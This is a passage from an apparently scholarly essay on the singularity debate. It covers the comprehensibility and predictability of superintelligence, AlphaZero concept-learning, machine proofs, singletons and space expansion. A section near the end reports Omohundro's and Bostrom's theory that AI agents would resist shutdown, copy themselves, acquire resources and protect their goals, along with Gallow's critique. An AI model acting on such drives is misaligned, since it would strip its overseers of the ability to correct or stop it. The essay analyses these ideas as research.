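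The argument also assumes that intelligence lies on a single scale, so that the gap between two minds has a definite size. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. To take an extreme case, a pocket calculator far surpasses everyone at arithmetic, yet engineers understand it completely. If minds differ along many dimensions, the size of the gap on one of them is a poor guide to whether humans will fail to understand an AI.

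### Perceptual Transcends

Yudkowsky tried to explain why humans could not understand such minds by describing a mechanism instead of comparing humans to animals. When he announced "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, he said he wanted the essay to drive home the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than humans. Two weeks later, a list member who wrote as Twirlip asked how he could be so sure, since intelligence might level off at some universal point.

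Yudkowsky answered with definitions from the essay. A mind has *semantic primitives*, the units of thought it grasps at once, and it combines them into larger *semantic structures*. In a *Perceptual Transcend*, the structures of one generation become the primitives of the next. Everything the old mind could comprehend is obvious to the new mind once someone shows it, and anything the old mind could have invented is obvious even without help.

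Yudkowsky wrote that a mind one Perceptual Transcend above humanity would take in all of human knowledge in a single flash, as people now take in a picture. Humans go through a smaller version of this change when they learn to read. A child spells out each word letter by letter, while an adult sees the word at once and can pay attention to the story.

He thought a Perceptual Transcend would be fairly easy to engineer with enough computing power, because a computer could automate any structure until it worked as a primitive. He left open whether the new mind would also invent new kinds of structure, but argued that it could instead build the old kinds out of the new primitives. People could then simulate its thoughts only through "billions of years of labor". He admitted that he had invented the concept in perhaps thirty seconds. He doubted there would be a second Perceptual Transcend, because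 such minds would probably find better methods.

A mind could be beyond human understanding if its thoughts were built up in many layers above human thought. Suppose each thought combines ten thoughts from the layer below. A thought three layers above the human level then contains a thousand human thoughts, which a patient person could work through in an afternoon. A thought ten layers up contains ten billion, which would take 317 years at one per second. The person would also have to remember how they all fitted together.

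By Yudkowsky's definition, the things that become obvious are things the earlier mind could already comprehend, so none of this makes a thought impossible for humans to understand. Damien Sullivan had objected on these grounds in a 1996 essay for the list, which he reused as his comment for Hanson. He pictured all truths as a square and all human knowledge as a branching tree inside it. A new superintelligence might find every existing branch obvious and quickly explore several more layers, but it would still be inside the square, and a broad-minded human with enough time might well follow it along the new branches.

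### The butterfly

Hal Finney questioned the second premise, that goldfish cannot understand humans, using insects as his example instead of fish. He granted that insects do not understand people, but argued that this is no evidence about what happens when a creature that does understand things meets a greater one, because insects probably do not understand anything.

To make the comparison fair, Finney considered what insects can do. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to. Evolution has in effect built a model of the world into it, and Finney found that this model works reasonably well on humans at its own level of detail. The butterfly treats a person as a large animal and flies away, which is sensible because some people try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have long thrived on or around people without understanding what people think about.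 Humans might likewise draw some simple and correct conclusions about posthumans without understanding their thoughts.

The butterfly's success took millions of generations, in which insects with worse models died. It also holds only as long as people act like other large animals. The insect's model does not prepare it for a farmer spraying a field or a city paving a meadow. People facing a superintelligence would have little time to learn from such losses, and they would be most interested in actions that nobody had seen before.

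Finney's argument is about predicting what a mind will do without following its thoughts, which is a different problem from understanding it. It does not refute any of the three versions of incomprehensibility, but it removes the support they seemed to get from the examples of insects and fish.

### Hanson's threshold

Hanson argued that the ability to understand other minds depends mainly on whether a creature can think abstractly at all, and then on how much it knows about minds. He therefore rejected the premise that understanding fails in proportion to the gap between two minds. In his account, goldfish cannot think abstractly, but humans became able to when they acquired general language, perhaps because life in large tribes required them to keep track of who thought what about whom.

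He supported this with a distinction that theories of language, logic and computation make between very restricted systems and general ones, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. Animals have impressive special skills but little ability to abstract from their experience or communicate it. If human minds are already general, a greater mind might have more knowledge and skill without a similar divide separating it from humans.

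Two months earlier, in *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) had explained why the idea of a superintelligence that humans could not understand bothered him. Researchers in AI, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind had developed many concepts for describing minds, and with these one could imagine a wide variety of possible minds. Anyone who believed in an incomprehensible superintelligence had to believe that researchers had missed the important concepts. Older researchers complained that each generation reinvented the same ideas under new names. If the believers were right, this would be because human minds cannot understand the ideas that matter.

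Hanson admitted that the apparent generality of human language and computation had "seduced" him. He thought that people, though slow and with unreliable memories, could understand "just about anything important" if enough of them had enough time. He added in his comment that individuals may be able to handle only so much complexity, but that humanity as a whole has no such limit, since groups already manage systems that no single member understands.

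If a thousand specialists each understand a thousandth of a plan, it isn't clear that anyone understands the plan. No single engineer may fully understand an aircraft, but a pilot can still rely on it because the engineers divided it into parts with simple connections. A superintelligence would have no reason to organize its thoughts in this way.

Hanson's evidence for the threshold has a similar weakness. He wrote that some "really stupid" computer intelligences can understand almost anything if people explain it in enough detail. A computer can carry out almost any procedure that someone spells out for it, but this doesn't show that it understands the procedure, a distinction Yudkowsky emphasized.

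### Computers of different speeds

Sullivan made the most ambitious argument that humans could understand any thought. In 1936, Alan Turing described a simple machine that can imitate every other machine of its kind if it has the right instructions and enough tape to write on. Computers that can do this are called *universal*. Given enough memory, they can all compute the same things, and differ only in how long they take.

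A person with a pencil can follow the same instructions, so people are universal too. Sullivan concluded that superhuman minds would differ from human ones in degree, as a Pentium differs from an older chip, or a computer with 16 megabytes of memory from one with four kilobytes. A difference in kind would be like that between any computer and a wristwatch, and he thought the existence of such a difference above humanity was "purely a matter of belief". His "very vague thesis" was that all undamaged humans and other thinking beings can comprehend the same things, though he noted that he might never know if he was wrong.

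Sullivan also found the opposite view slightly incoherent. People who expect AI to reach the human level usually assume that thought is a kind of computation, so they cannot also suppose that a self-improving AI will become something beyond computation. "If the computer can emulate me," he wrote, "I can emulate the computer."

Leitl had told him earlier that day that he had trouble believing in a superintelligence he could understand to any meaningful extent. If he could understand it, Leitl argued, either it would not be a superintelligence or he would be its peer. This argument makes superintelligence incomprehensible by definition. If superintelligence only means outperforming people at intellectual tasks, the conclusion doesn't follow, because people regularly understand ideas they could never have come up with. A student can follow Newton's account of planetary orbits without being Newton's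 peer.

Yudkowsky's own definitions allow for this. He compared the difference between what a mind can invent and what it can comprehend to the difference between P and NP in computer science. Roughly, P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains the problems for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. A large sudoku, for example, is much easier to check than to solve.

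Sullivan replied to Leitl that they might be using different definitions. The superintelligences he had in mind were "bigger and faster, but understandable", first in principle and eventually in detail, though the detailed understanding might come too late to be useful. He imagined an 8086, an Intel chip from 1978, trying to break the encryption keys of a "786", a chip several generations newer that changed its keys every day.

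In this example, the old chip could decrypt the 786's messages in principle, but doing so would take far too long in practice. The standard cipher of the time had 2⁵⁶ possible keys, about 72 quadrillion. If the chip tested ten thousand keys a second, it could need more than 200,000 years to find a key that was in use for one day.

Nielsen, who worked on quantum computing, had already made this point that evening. He wrote that universal machines can compute the same functions but may need enormously different resources. A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, and each added qubit roughly doubles how many numbers an ordinary computer needs to describe the machine's state. For 300 qubits it needs 2³⁰⁰ numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the brain is an ordinary computer, no brain, however large, could simulate even a modest quantum computer.

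Physicists understand quantum computers without simulating 300 qubits in their heads, so simulating a thing cannot be necessary for understanding it. Hanson gave quantum computers as an example of how much people can learn about a new kind of machine after a few years of serious thought.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky replied to Sullivan that being able to carry out a process's steps isn't sufficient for understanding it. He called Sullivan's theory "flat wrong", but said this was infinitely better than "not even wrong". His example was a process that no Turing machine with fewer than a quintillion (10¹⁸) states could reproduce. A person with endless paper could carry out its steps, but the brain has only about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its neurons, and could never represent what the whole process was doing. The person would understand it no better than silicon atoms understand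 the chip they belong to. Similarly, a dog trained to push a Turing machine's tokens around would learn nothing about the program.

A very large system can still be understandable. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and physicists understand it well with a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Yudkowsky assumed that his process had no such summary, and he doubted that real superintelligences would use anything so large. He relied more on density than on size. When programmers improve code, they remove repetition, which makes it shorter and often harder to follow. He expected a smart enough posthuman to write short programs that people could read but not understand, because too many properties would interact on too many levels.

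Mathematics already has simple processes whose behavior humans have not been able to explain. One starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. A child can carry out the steps, and computer checks have shown that every starting number up to at least 10²⁰ eventually leads to 1. Nobody knows why, or whether this is true of all starting numbers.

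This defeats the simplest form of Sullivan's argument, because a person can follow every step of a process without understanding the whole. But it does not show that some thoughts are beyond humans. People have failed to solve the problem for decades, yet someone may solve it next year with an explanation students can follow.

### Vinge's retreat

Hanson claimed that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this, but offered some points that gave him an intuition against it. He apologised that several of them depended on guesses about what superhumans would be like, in particular on analogies with distributed computer systems.

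He was therefore more confident in the mild version than in the strong one. He still found the mild version, that progress would become less understandable, very credible, and it was the second of his two core points. His intuition also supported the strong version, that people could not know superhumans at all, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" like Hanson's increasingly plausible.

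He then described a superhuman that people might find fairly easy to imagine. Self-awareness is probably a small part of what goes on in a person's mind, and much of the rest, including creativity, works without it. Marvin Minsky's "society of mind" theory describes a person as many simpler agents working together. A superhuman might contain a far more complicated society, with a top agent no deeper than a human being. That agent would be much like a person with "extraordinarily good 'intuition'", and the society as a whole would be more creative and competent than anyone alive.

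Humans could talk with a superhuman creature, but it might not be able to explain its best ideas. People recognise a friend's face immediately but can't say how they did it, and the conscious part of the creature's mind might know as little about how it made its discoveries. Neither the creature nor humans would then have access to the thinking behind them.

Vinge's other picture comes from a 1996 essay that he attached to his replies. It describes a worldwide network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. They join into huge minds to work on a difficult problem and later break up into "smaller souls", perhaps of merely human size. The description is easy to follow because bacteria exchange genes and companies merge and split in a similar way. Being one of these minds is harder to imagine, because a human's sense of self depends on staying a single person. Vinge called the idea frightening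 for that reason. It is his strongest example of alien thought, but it gives no reason to think that humans could not understand such thought.

### Cognitive closure and universal explainers

Philosophers have also disagreed about whether some things are beyond human understanding. Colin McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* defined *cognitive closure*. A mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property or theory. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat can't, and a human may be able to grasp things that a monkey can't. McGinn saw no reason why humans should be able to grasp everything, since their brains are also biological organs with a particular history.

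He argued that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that people cannot form the concept of it. Looking inward shows them only their experience, and looking at a brain shows them only tissue, so neither method gives them a concept that connects the two. The connection would not be mysterious in itself, and a differently built mind might find it simple.

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch rejected the idea of minds that humans could not understand. He called people *universal explainers*. In his view, the ability to create explanations does not come in degrees, and any creature that has it can understand anything that anyone can explain. He thought computers could make up for a brain's lack of speed or memory. He also thought that believing in things that could be explained, but never by humans, was no better than believing in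 the supernatural.

Deutsch's argument resembles Sullivan's, with explanation in place of computation, and it has the same gap. Turing proved a precise result about machines that follow instructions, but nobody has proved a corresponding theorem about explanations, or defined them exactly enough to try. Deutsch infers universality from how much humans have already explained. That is impressive evidence, but it comes entirely from problems that humans have noticed.

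The comparison with animals is a weak point in McGinn's argument. Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys cannot even understand questions about electrons, whereas people can ask how a brain produces consciousness and are puzzled by it. Humans are therefore in a position that no monkey was ever in, much as Hanson claimed. A defender of closure can reply that the thoughts closed to humans would include questions that nobody can ask. This reply is consistent, but no observation could count against it.

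Deutsch denies only that some thoughts are closed to humans in principle. Even if he is right, an unaided person could not understand thoughts that require a million times the memory of a brain. A person who understood a posthuman by using a computer to supply that memory would already be on the way to becoming posthuman.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games. It became far stronger than any person. Although it is not a superintelligence, it offers a way to test whether people can learn ideas from a system that surpasses them and did not learn from them.

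Lisa Schut and colleagues carried out such a test in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, first released in 2023. They searched the numbers that AlphaZero's network computes for each position, looking for patterns that accompanied its choice of one plan over a somewhat weaker one. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and applied two filters, which eliminated most of them. First, the concept had to fit AlphaZero's games better than games between strong human players, which suggested that it was new to people. Second, an earlier version of the program that did not know the concept had to be able to learn it from examples and then choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions.

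Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. Next, they saw the same positions with the moves that AlphaZero preferred. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better in the last stage than in the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each had only twelve to sixteen positions per stage, so the smallest gain was one more correct answer and the largest was five.

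The study had four players and no comparison group, so practice or luck could account for some of the improvement. If the result is right, it counts against the idea that a superhuman player's discoveries must all be beyond human understanding. The grandmasters had not found these ideas in a lifetime of chess, but they learned some of them from a few examples.

The result is limited because Schut and her colleagues had discarded the concepts that a weaker program could not learn, which most likely included any that humans could not learn. The grandmasters also received no explanation in words, because AlphaZero has none. They may have learned to recognise a kind of move without knowing why it works, which is roughly the position of Vinge's superhuman with good intuition.

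### Proofs written by machines

A mathematical proof is a better test of understanding than a chess move, because it is supposed to give the reasons. Computers produced proofs too long for anyone to read even before the current AI systems existed. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to settle whether whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same colour. This is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not once 7,825 is included. The proof took up 200 terabytes and would take about 250,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night.

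Each step of that proof is trivial, but there are too many steps for a person to follow, and the proof doesn't show why the pattern breaks at 7,825 rather than at another number.

The proofs that AI systems wrote in 2026 are quite different, since the systems learned from human mathematics and mostly write like human mathematicians. One concerned problem 1196 on a list of questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Joshua Zelinsky pointed out that the problem was fairly well known and that people had done a lot of work on it. The AI had mostly gone in a different direction from the existing literature, rather than adapting an obscure paper.

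A mathematician has to follow an approach at least in outline to judge that it is new. Specialists could therefore follow the proof to that extent, even though they had not found it themselves. This is another example of Yudkowsky's distinction between what people can invent and what they can comprehend. One proof cannot show that the next will be as readable, and a system trained on human papers is more likely than AlphaZero to think in ways that humans can follow.

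Mathematicians can now also be sure that a proof is correct without understanding it. If someone writes the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can check every step and confirm that the theorem follows from the axioms. The check does not show a reader why the theorem is true, so a future system could give mathematicians results that they trusted completely but could not explain.

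AI systems may write too many papers for people to read before they write papers too difficult for people to understand. Suppose an AI system wrote 700 readable papers in a month. If a mathematician needed a week to understand each one, understanding them all would take more than thirteen years. Working in parallel, 700 mathematicians could finish in a week, but each would have read only one paper.

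## A future that could not be predicted

*Unpredictability* is the claim that humans can know nothing useful in advance about the world after the singularity. Even if nobody could understand a superintelligence's thoughts, this claim would need a separate argument. In his comment for Hanson, Nielsen blurred the difference between incomprehensibility and unpredictability by using "Incomprehensibility Hypothesis" for the claim that nobody could make predictions beyond the arrival of a dominant AI.

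Understanding how something works and predicting its outcome are different abilities, and neither implies the other. A physicist can understand a roulette wheel completely and still not know where the ball will land. Someone watching a chess game can be baffled by a player's moves and still foresee how the game will turn out.

### Knowing the result but not the moves

Yudkowsky's 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used chess to illustrate the strong claim of the Event Horizon school. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play at its level, because anyone who could predict its moves could play just as well by making them.

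A year later, in *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explained why a forecaster can often predict an outcome without predicting the moves that lead to it. He was too weak a chess player to guess the next move of Garry Kasparov, then the most famous grandmaster. He would guess the same move for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster, whichever looked best to him. Yet he expected Kasparov to win, a prediction that a vast number of possible final positions would prove wrong. He compared this to being driven to the airport in a strange city. The passenger can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that he will arrive, provided that the driver wants him to catch his flight, plans competently and knows the streets.

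*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, adds a second machine to the example. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and an observer with no idea which is best gives each a 5% chance. The second machine picks one of the 20 at random, with equal chances. The observer assigns the same probabilities to each machine's next move, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random player. A strange move from Deep Blue should worry him more, since it probably has an advantage he missed, while one from the random player should reassure him.

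These predictions all depend on knowing the goal. A passenger who doesn't know where the driver wants to go can't predict the destination, however good the driver is. The chess example shows that a mind can be smarter than people and still be predictable to them, but it provides no facts about the world after the singularity.

### The opaque wall

Vinge came to the problem as a novelist. His story "Bookworm, Run!", published in the magazine *Analog* in 1966, was about a chimpanzee with computer-amplified intelligence. He never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first amplified human. When he once tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge law* reproduces a passage in which Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children, in disguise, or senile.

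By 1993 Vinge thought the whole profession had this problem. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years in the future, he wrote, but now their most careful extrapolations showed it arriving soon. Even an empire limited to the planets of one solar system seemed to belong to posthumans.

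Vinge found ways around this unpredictability in his own novels. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, *Marooned in Realtime* takes place on an Earth that an evolving humanity left long ago, so no character has to explain what the people who left became. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, he made superhuman thought impossible except towards the edge of the galaxy. He told the magazine Strange Horizons that he found it hard to imagine a plausible interstellar civilisation that had not been through a singularity.

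Novelists' difficulty was real, but it is weak evidence for unpredictability, because a novelist has to know much more than a forecaster does. Someone who knows that Kasparov will win a chess game still can't write down the moves in advance, and the motives, dialogue and particular events in a novel are like those moves.

### The blank-slate test

Yudkowsky had a better argument. In his comment for Hanson, he wrote that anyone who argues about life after the singularity must be able to program the argument into a blank-slate AI, a mind that shares no human assumptions. People usually imagine the future by changing parts of the present, which he thought was a habit of beings with little time and little control over their surroundings. In *Singularity Analysis*, he described how a major insight into his own code had sometimes let him throw out an entire program. A superintelligence would have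 no reason to alter things it could rebuild from scratch, so an old feature would survive only if the superintelligence would have invented it anyway.

He named three foundations of ordinary life that he expected to disappear:

- *Evolution*. Natural selection shaped human bodies and feelings, but a superintelligence would design better than natural selection does.
- *Physics as people meet it*. Yudkowsky complained that a basketball in flight uses septillions of potential computing elements to solve one simple equation, that of its own path. He expected a superintelligence to simulate the ball and put the rest of the matter to work.
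- *Human game theory*. Most social feelings, and therefore most of society, come from dealing with rivals and partners. After the singularity there might be no conflicting goals, no limited resources, or only one agent.

To convince the blank-slate AI that posthumans will use money, a forecaster would have to explain why there will be separate owners, why anything will be scarce, and why the owners will trade instead of merging or taking from each other. Each step might be right, but she couldn't defend any of them by saying that people have always had money.

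The test rules out a great deal of casual futurism, but some arguments pass it. An AI that had never heard of human beings could still work out that signals do not travel faster than light. Broderick wrote that perhaps only "the austere rules of game-theory, and the remote laws of physics" would still offer guidance after the middle of the twenty-first century. Yudkowsky himself thought that the inner workings of the singularity were beyond human comprehension, but he allowed that its observable behaviour might follow a few simple rules, and said he might even bet on it.

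### Nielsen's limits

Few events are as certain as sunrise, so Nielsen proposed a lower standard for prediction. Under his standard, people can predict the future to the extent that they do not consider every possible future equally likely, so ruling some futures out is enough. For example, nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 American presidential election, but the evidence beforehand made it very likely.

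He started with physics. Einstein's theory of relativity implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, and physicists have good reasons to think that neither is possible. So whatever a superintelligence created in 2030 was thinking, it could not affect the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away, for about 2.5 million years.

Known laws can also contain limits that nobody has noticed. In 1982 two groups used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Nielsen concluded that people could learn a lot about the limits of future technology without being able to describe the technology.

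Other limits come from mathematics. Nielsen's example was the Succinct Circuit Value problem. A circuit is a network of simple logical switches, and the task is to find its output. This is easy given a list of every switch, but the succinct version gives only a short description of an enormous circuit. A description with 100-bit addresses can describe 2¹⁰⁰ switches. A machine that worked through a billion billion of them per second would take about 40,000 years, and with 120 bits it would take three times the age of the universe. Faster methods exist for some of these circuits, but mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer can solve the problem efficiently in general. Nielsen overstated the result by writing that the proof also covered quantum computers. Experts firmly believe that the same limit applies to them, but have not proved it.

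Vinge recalled claiming, perhaps through a character, that after the singularity any goal a human could state would be attainable if its success could be measured objectively. He conceded that Nielsen's examples showed that some clear goals are not attainable.

By Nielsen's standard, the claim that the future would be unpredictable is almost certainly false. But the standard is very low, and he conceded that such limits are arguably not the interesting ones. They determine when a superintelligence could first reach Andromeda, but not whether it would want to go or whether anyone would still be living on Earth. He was unsure whether people could say much about future political and economic institutions, since they are bad at forecasting even the present ones.

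### Hanson's competition

Hanson thought people could make some predictions about institutions. He saw vision fading "into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than stopping at a wall as Vinge did, and he used economics and natural selection to look further. These tools suit the purpose because people can use them to predict what will become common when many agents compete, even if nobody knows what the individual agents want.

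He had tried this in 1994 in *If Uploads Come First*. Suppose an upload can earn $20 an hour and the computer that runs it costs $1 an hour. Anyone who makes another copy gains $19 for every hour it works, so people keep making copies until competition between them pushes the wage down to a little over $1. Even if many uploads hated being copied, the few who didn't mind would soon make up nearly the whole population.

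Nobody needs to understand an upload's thoughts to predict that wages would fall, but the prediction assumes that nobody can stop the copying. A single power that ran the world could limit the number of copies and keep wages high. In his comment, Bostrom likewise expected economic rationality to make some behaviour predictable if there were several independent competitors.

### Bostrom's tracks

Bostrom suggested looking at values to predict the future of a world without competitors. He argued that people will create the first superintelligences, or become them, so they should be able to influence what those minds want. A superintelligence would also have the technology to reshape the world as it wished. Predicting the result would then require working out what its makers will value.

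He called this the *track hypothesis*. Each value that influential people are likely to hold at the time defines an *attractor*, a state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. Once events are on the track towards an attractor, they continue until they reach it. For example, if the makers care only about pleasure, matter throughout colonised space gradually turns into whatever structures contain the most pleasure. The forecaster therefore has only a few possible outcomes to consider instead of an unlimited number.

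Bostrom saw that this could leave people knowing, for example, that the universe would contain as much pleasure as possible, but unable to calculate what such a universe would look like. The hypothesis also assumes that the makers of a superintelligence do not give it values they never intended. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one.

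Yudkowsky rejected the idea that the makers' values would last. He expected a mind that kept redesigning itself to drop any goal it could not justify, and he saw an 85% chance that rational goals were certain to prevail beyond some level of intelligence. If he was right, a forecaster would learn nothing from knowing the makers. All superintelligences would end up following the same course, and humans wouldn't know where it led. Bostrom replied in effect that a mind has no reason to change its most fundamental values, because it would judge the change by those values. Yudkowsky later accepted this view.

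A more practical weakness of the track hypothesis is that it works best if one group wins outright. Several groups with different values might fight, bargain or divide up space, and the result of a bargain may resemble none of the attractors.

### Expansion into space

Bostrom's most specific prediction was that a superintelligence would colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The track hypothesis gives a reason for this expansion that hardly depends on which track is followed. Maximising pleasure requires matter and energy, and so does maximising the number of park benches. A superintelligence would have reason to stay at home only if its values could be fully satisfied within a small region or ruled out disturbing the stars.

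Hanson reached a similar conclusion with an argument about selection in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He admitted that the preferences of advanced civilisations looked hopelessly uncertain. But if nothing travels faster than light, colonists who stop or turn back cannot slow those ahead of them, and those at the frontier will descend from the colonists who spread fastest. Even if 99% of posthumans preferred to meditate at home, the remaining 1% would still fill the galaxy. From this argument he tried to calculate how long colonists would stay in one place and how many ships they would send on.

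The main evidence against expansion is that astronomers have seen no sign of it. At half the speed of light, a civilisation could cross the Milky Way in about 200,000 years, or about 0.002% of the galaxy's age of at least ten billion years. If civilisations commonly reach a singularity and then expand, one of them should have reached Earth long ago. This puzzle is called the *Fermi paradox*, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

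Vinge suggested that civilisations elsewhere were so strange that humans could not interact with them. Bostrom disagreed, since he expected a civilisation expanding in a sphere to be hard to overlook. Yudkowsky proposed several other explanations in *Singularity Analysis*. He gave a "moderate probability" to *leakage*, in which superintelligences find this universe inhospitable and escape, perhaps leaving a few artefacts behind. He thought it less likely that rival powers block one another's projects across the galaxy until nothing visible remains. Vinge wondered whether superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where closely packed parts could exchange signals faster.

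Hanson's selection argument is a serious problem for explanations of this kind, because they have to hold for everybody. If leakage is possible but one group in a thousand stays behind and spreads, the sky should still look different. An explanation that keeps civilisations from appearing, or destroys them early, avoids this problem. Vinge said in 1998 that self-destruction would explain the silence better than the singularity would. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Toby Ord argued that the silence should not surprise anyone. When they took full account of how little scientists know about the origin of life and intelligence, they found a substantial probability that humans are alone in the observable universe.

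If they are right, the lack of any sign of aliens is not evidence against Bostrom's prediction, because there were no aliens to expand into space. His prediction remains plausible, though it doesn't describe what the colonists would be like.

### One power or many

Whether the future will contain a singleton affects nearly every other prediction, because Hanson's economics requires competitors and Bostrom's tracks work best without them. The dispute depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. Suppose one of two equally good projects starts thirty days before the other. If their capability doubles every two years, the leader is 3% ahead. If it doubles every day, the leader is about a billion times more capable and can probably do what it likes with the other project.

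In his comment for Hanson, Sandberg argued that such a lead was unlikely. He discussed *dominant technologies*, which give their first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else, and set four conditions for one:

- No other technology can stop it, including simple methods such as hiding and infiltration.
- The owner is so far ahead that it can prevent anyone from developing a similar or competing technology.
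- The owner can detect such attempts.
- The owner is clearly willing to use the technology to dominate, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

He pointed out that nuclear weapons had failed as a dominant technology. The United States had them to itself from 1945 to 1949 but could not control their development worldwide. It did not meet the condition on detection, because the Soviet test of August 1949 came earlier than American intelligence had expected. It had also been unwilling to use its monopoly to conquer its rivals.

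Sandberg expected superintelligence to emerge from a similar crowd of earlier research, prototypes and competing groups. He also doubted that a small group could get far ahead in everything, because modern projects need specialists from many fields. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. Yudkowsky, who disagreed with him about most things, also doubted that programming nanotechnology would be easy enough to give one group control of the material world.

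Sandberg's point about specialists is strong for a human group but much weaker for a superintelligence, which might copy itself to fill every post. It could also watch for rivals more closely than the American government could in the 1940s. His conditions are still a better guide than the bare assertion that the first superintelligence will win, because each can be checked separately. However, they cover only domination by force. Bostrom's concept also includes a world government that countries create by agreement, which could happen without any dominant technology.

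### Goals that most agents would share

In the decade after the debate, arguments like Bostrom's about matter and energy grew into a general theory. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a robot whose only goal is to win at chess would have other *drives* that nobody had to program into it, unless its designers took special precautions. It would resist being switched off, because a robot that is off wins no games. It would try to copy itself onto other machines and gather resources, because both would help it play. It would also protect its goal, since a future version that had stopped caring about chess would win fewer games.

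Bostrom generalised the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which makes the park benches of 1998 a serious possibility. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate goals would help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals, improving one's thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

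The passenger who doesn't know the destination can still predict that the driver will probably stop for fuel. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of a huge alien machine containing superconducting cables. People could guess that the cables carry power efficiently, and that an intelligent being designed them, without knowing what the power is for. This reasoning also does well on Yudkowsky's blank-slate test, because it involves only goals, means and obstacles.

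The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputed how much follows from it. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he used decision theory to examine agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that rationality alone would bias them towards keeping their desires, towards acts that leave less to chance, and towards acts that give them more choices later. He found no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including self-improvement and the acquisition of resources. An agent chooses between whole courses of action that differ in more than the resources they provide, so a random desire may favour one that provides fewer.

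Developers do not pick an AI's desires at random, though. They want it to complete projects in the world, and money, energy and staying switched on help with most projects. Gallow's result therefore weakens the claim that rationality by itself produces these drives, and makes the prediction depend more on which goals developers instil. This is closer to Bostrom's 1998 advice to study an AI's makers.

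### A reason to steer

Bostrom thought the dispute had practical consequences. If people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no way to judge how their present actions would affect it, and therefore no reason to try to make it go well or to prefer one AI design over another. He regretted that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity, because it tended to "create a mental block".

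Sandberg had the same complaint about discussions on the list. Many ended with the claim that nobody could predict anything about the world after the singularity, which he compared to believers ending an inquiry with "It is the Will of God". He thought this claim also made people feel helpless, because they came to see the singularity as all-powerful and inevitable.

Even those who stressed how little people could know about life after the singularity still made predictions about it. Yudkowsky wanted the singularity to come soon because he predicted, very optimistically, that the minds after it would be better at working out what is good and at bringing it about.

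Hanson reported that many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the world after the singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Vinge answered that he liked to speculate about superhumans despite his intuition that they were unknowable, and that in a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death that we do so". He did not say the same of a hard takeoff, which he thought more likely. But a hard takeoff would leave people no time to think once it had begun, so they would have to make their predictions beforehand.

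## Uplift by a superintelligence

Porter's coin toss also produced the prediction that a superintelligence "would not uplift" human beings. The word "uplift" comes from the novels of David Brin, one of the thirteen commenters. In *Startide Rising* (1983) and its companion books, almost every intelligent species got its intelligence from an older one, which altered its genes over many generations until it could talk and build spaceships. Humans seem to have become intelligent without help, and have begun to uplift chimpanzees and dolphins.

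Brin's older species expect service in return for raising a younger one, which may have to serve them for 100,000 years. A superintelligence would not have this motive, because it could build better servants than humans. Anyone who predicts that it would raise humanity must therefore find another motive, and must also show that it could do so and that a person would still be the same person afterwards.

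### Ways to raise a mind

Uplift in Brin's sense changes a species through its descendants, so living dolphins would not get any smarter. A superintelligence that improved humanity this way would likewise do nothing for people already alive. Biologists have taken a small step in this direction. In 2019 a Chinese team reported breeding eleven rhesus monkeys with a human gene involved in brain growth. The five that survived to be tested did somewhat better on short-term memory than ordinary monkeys.

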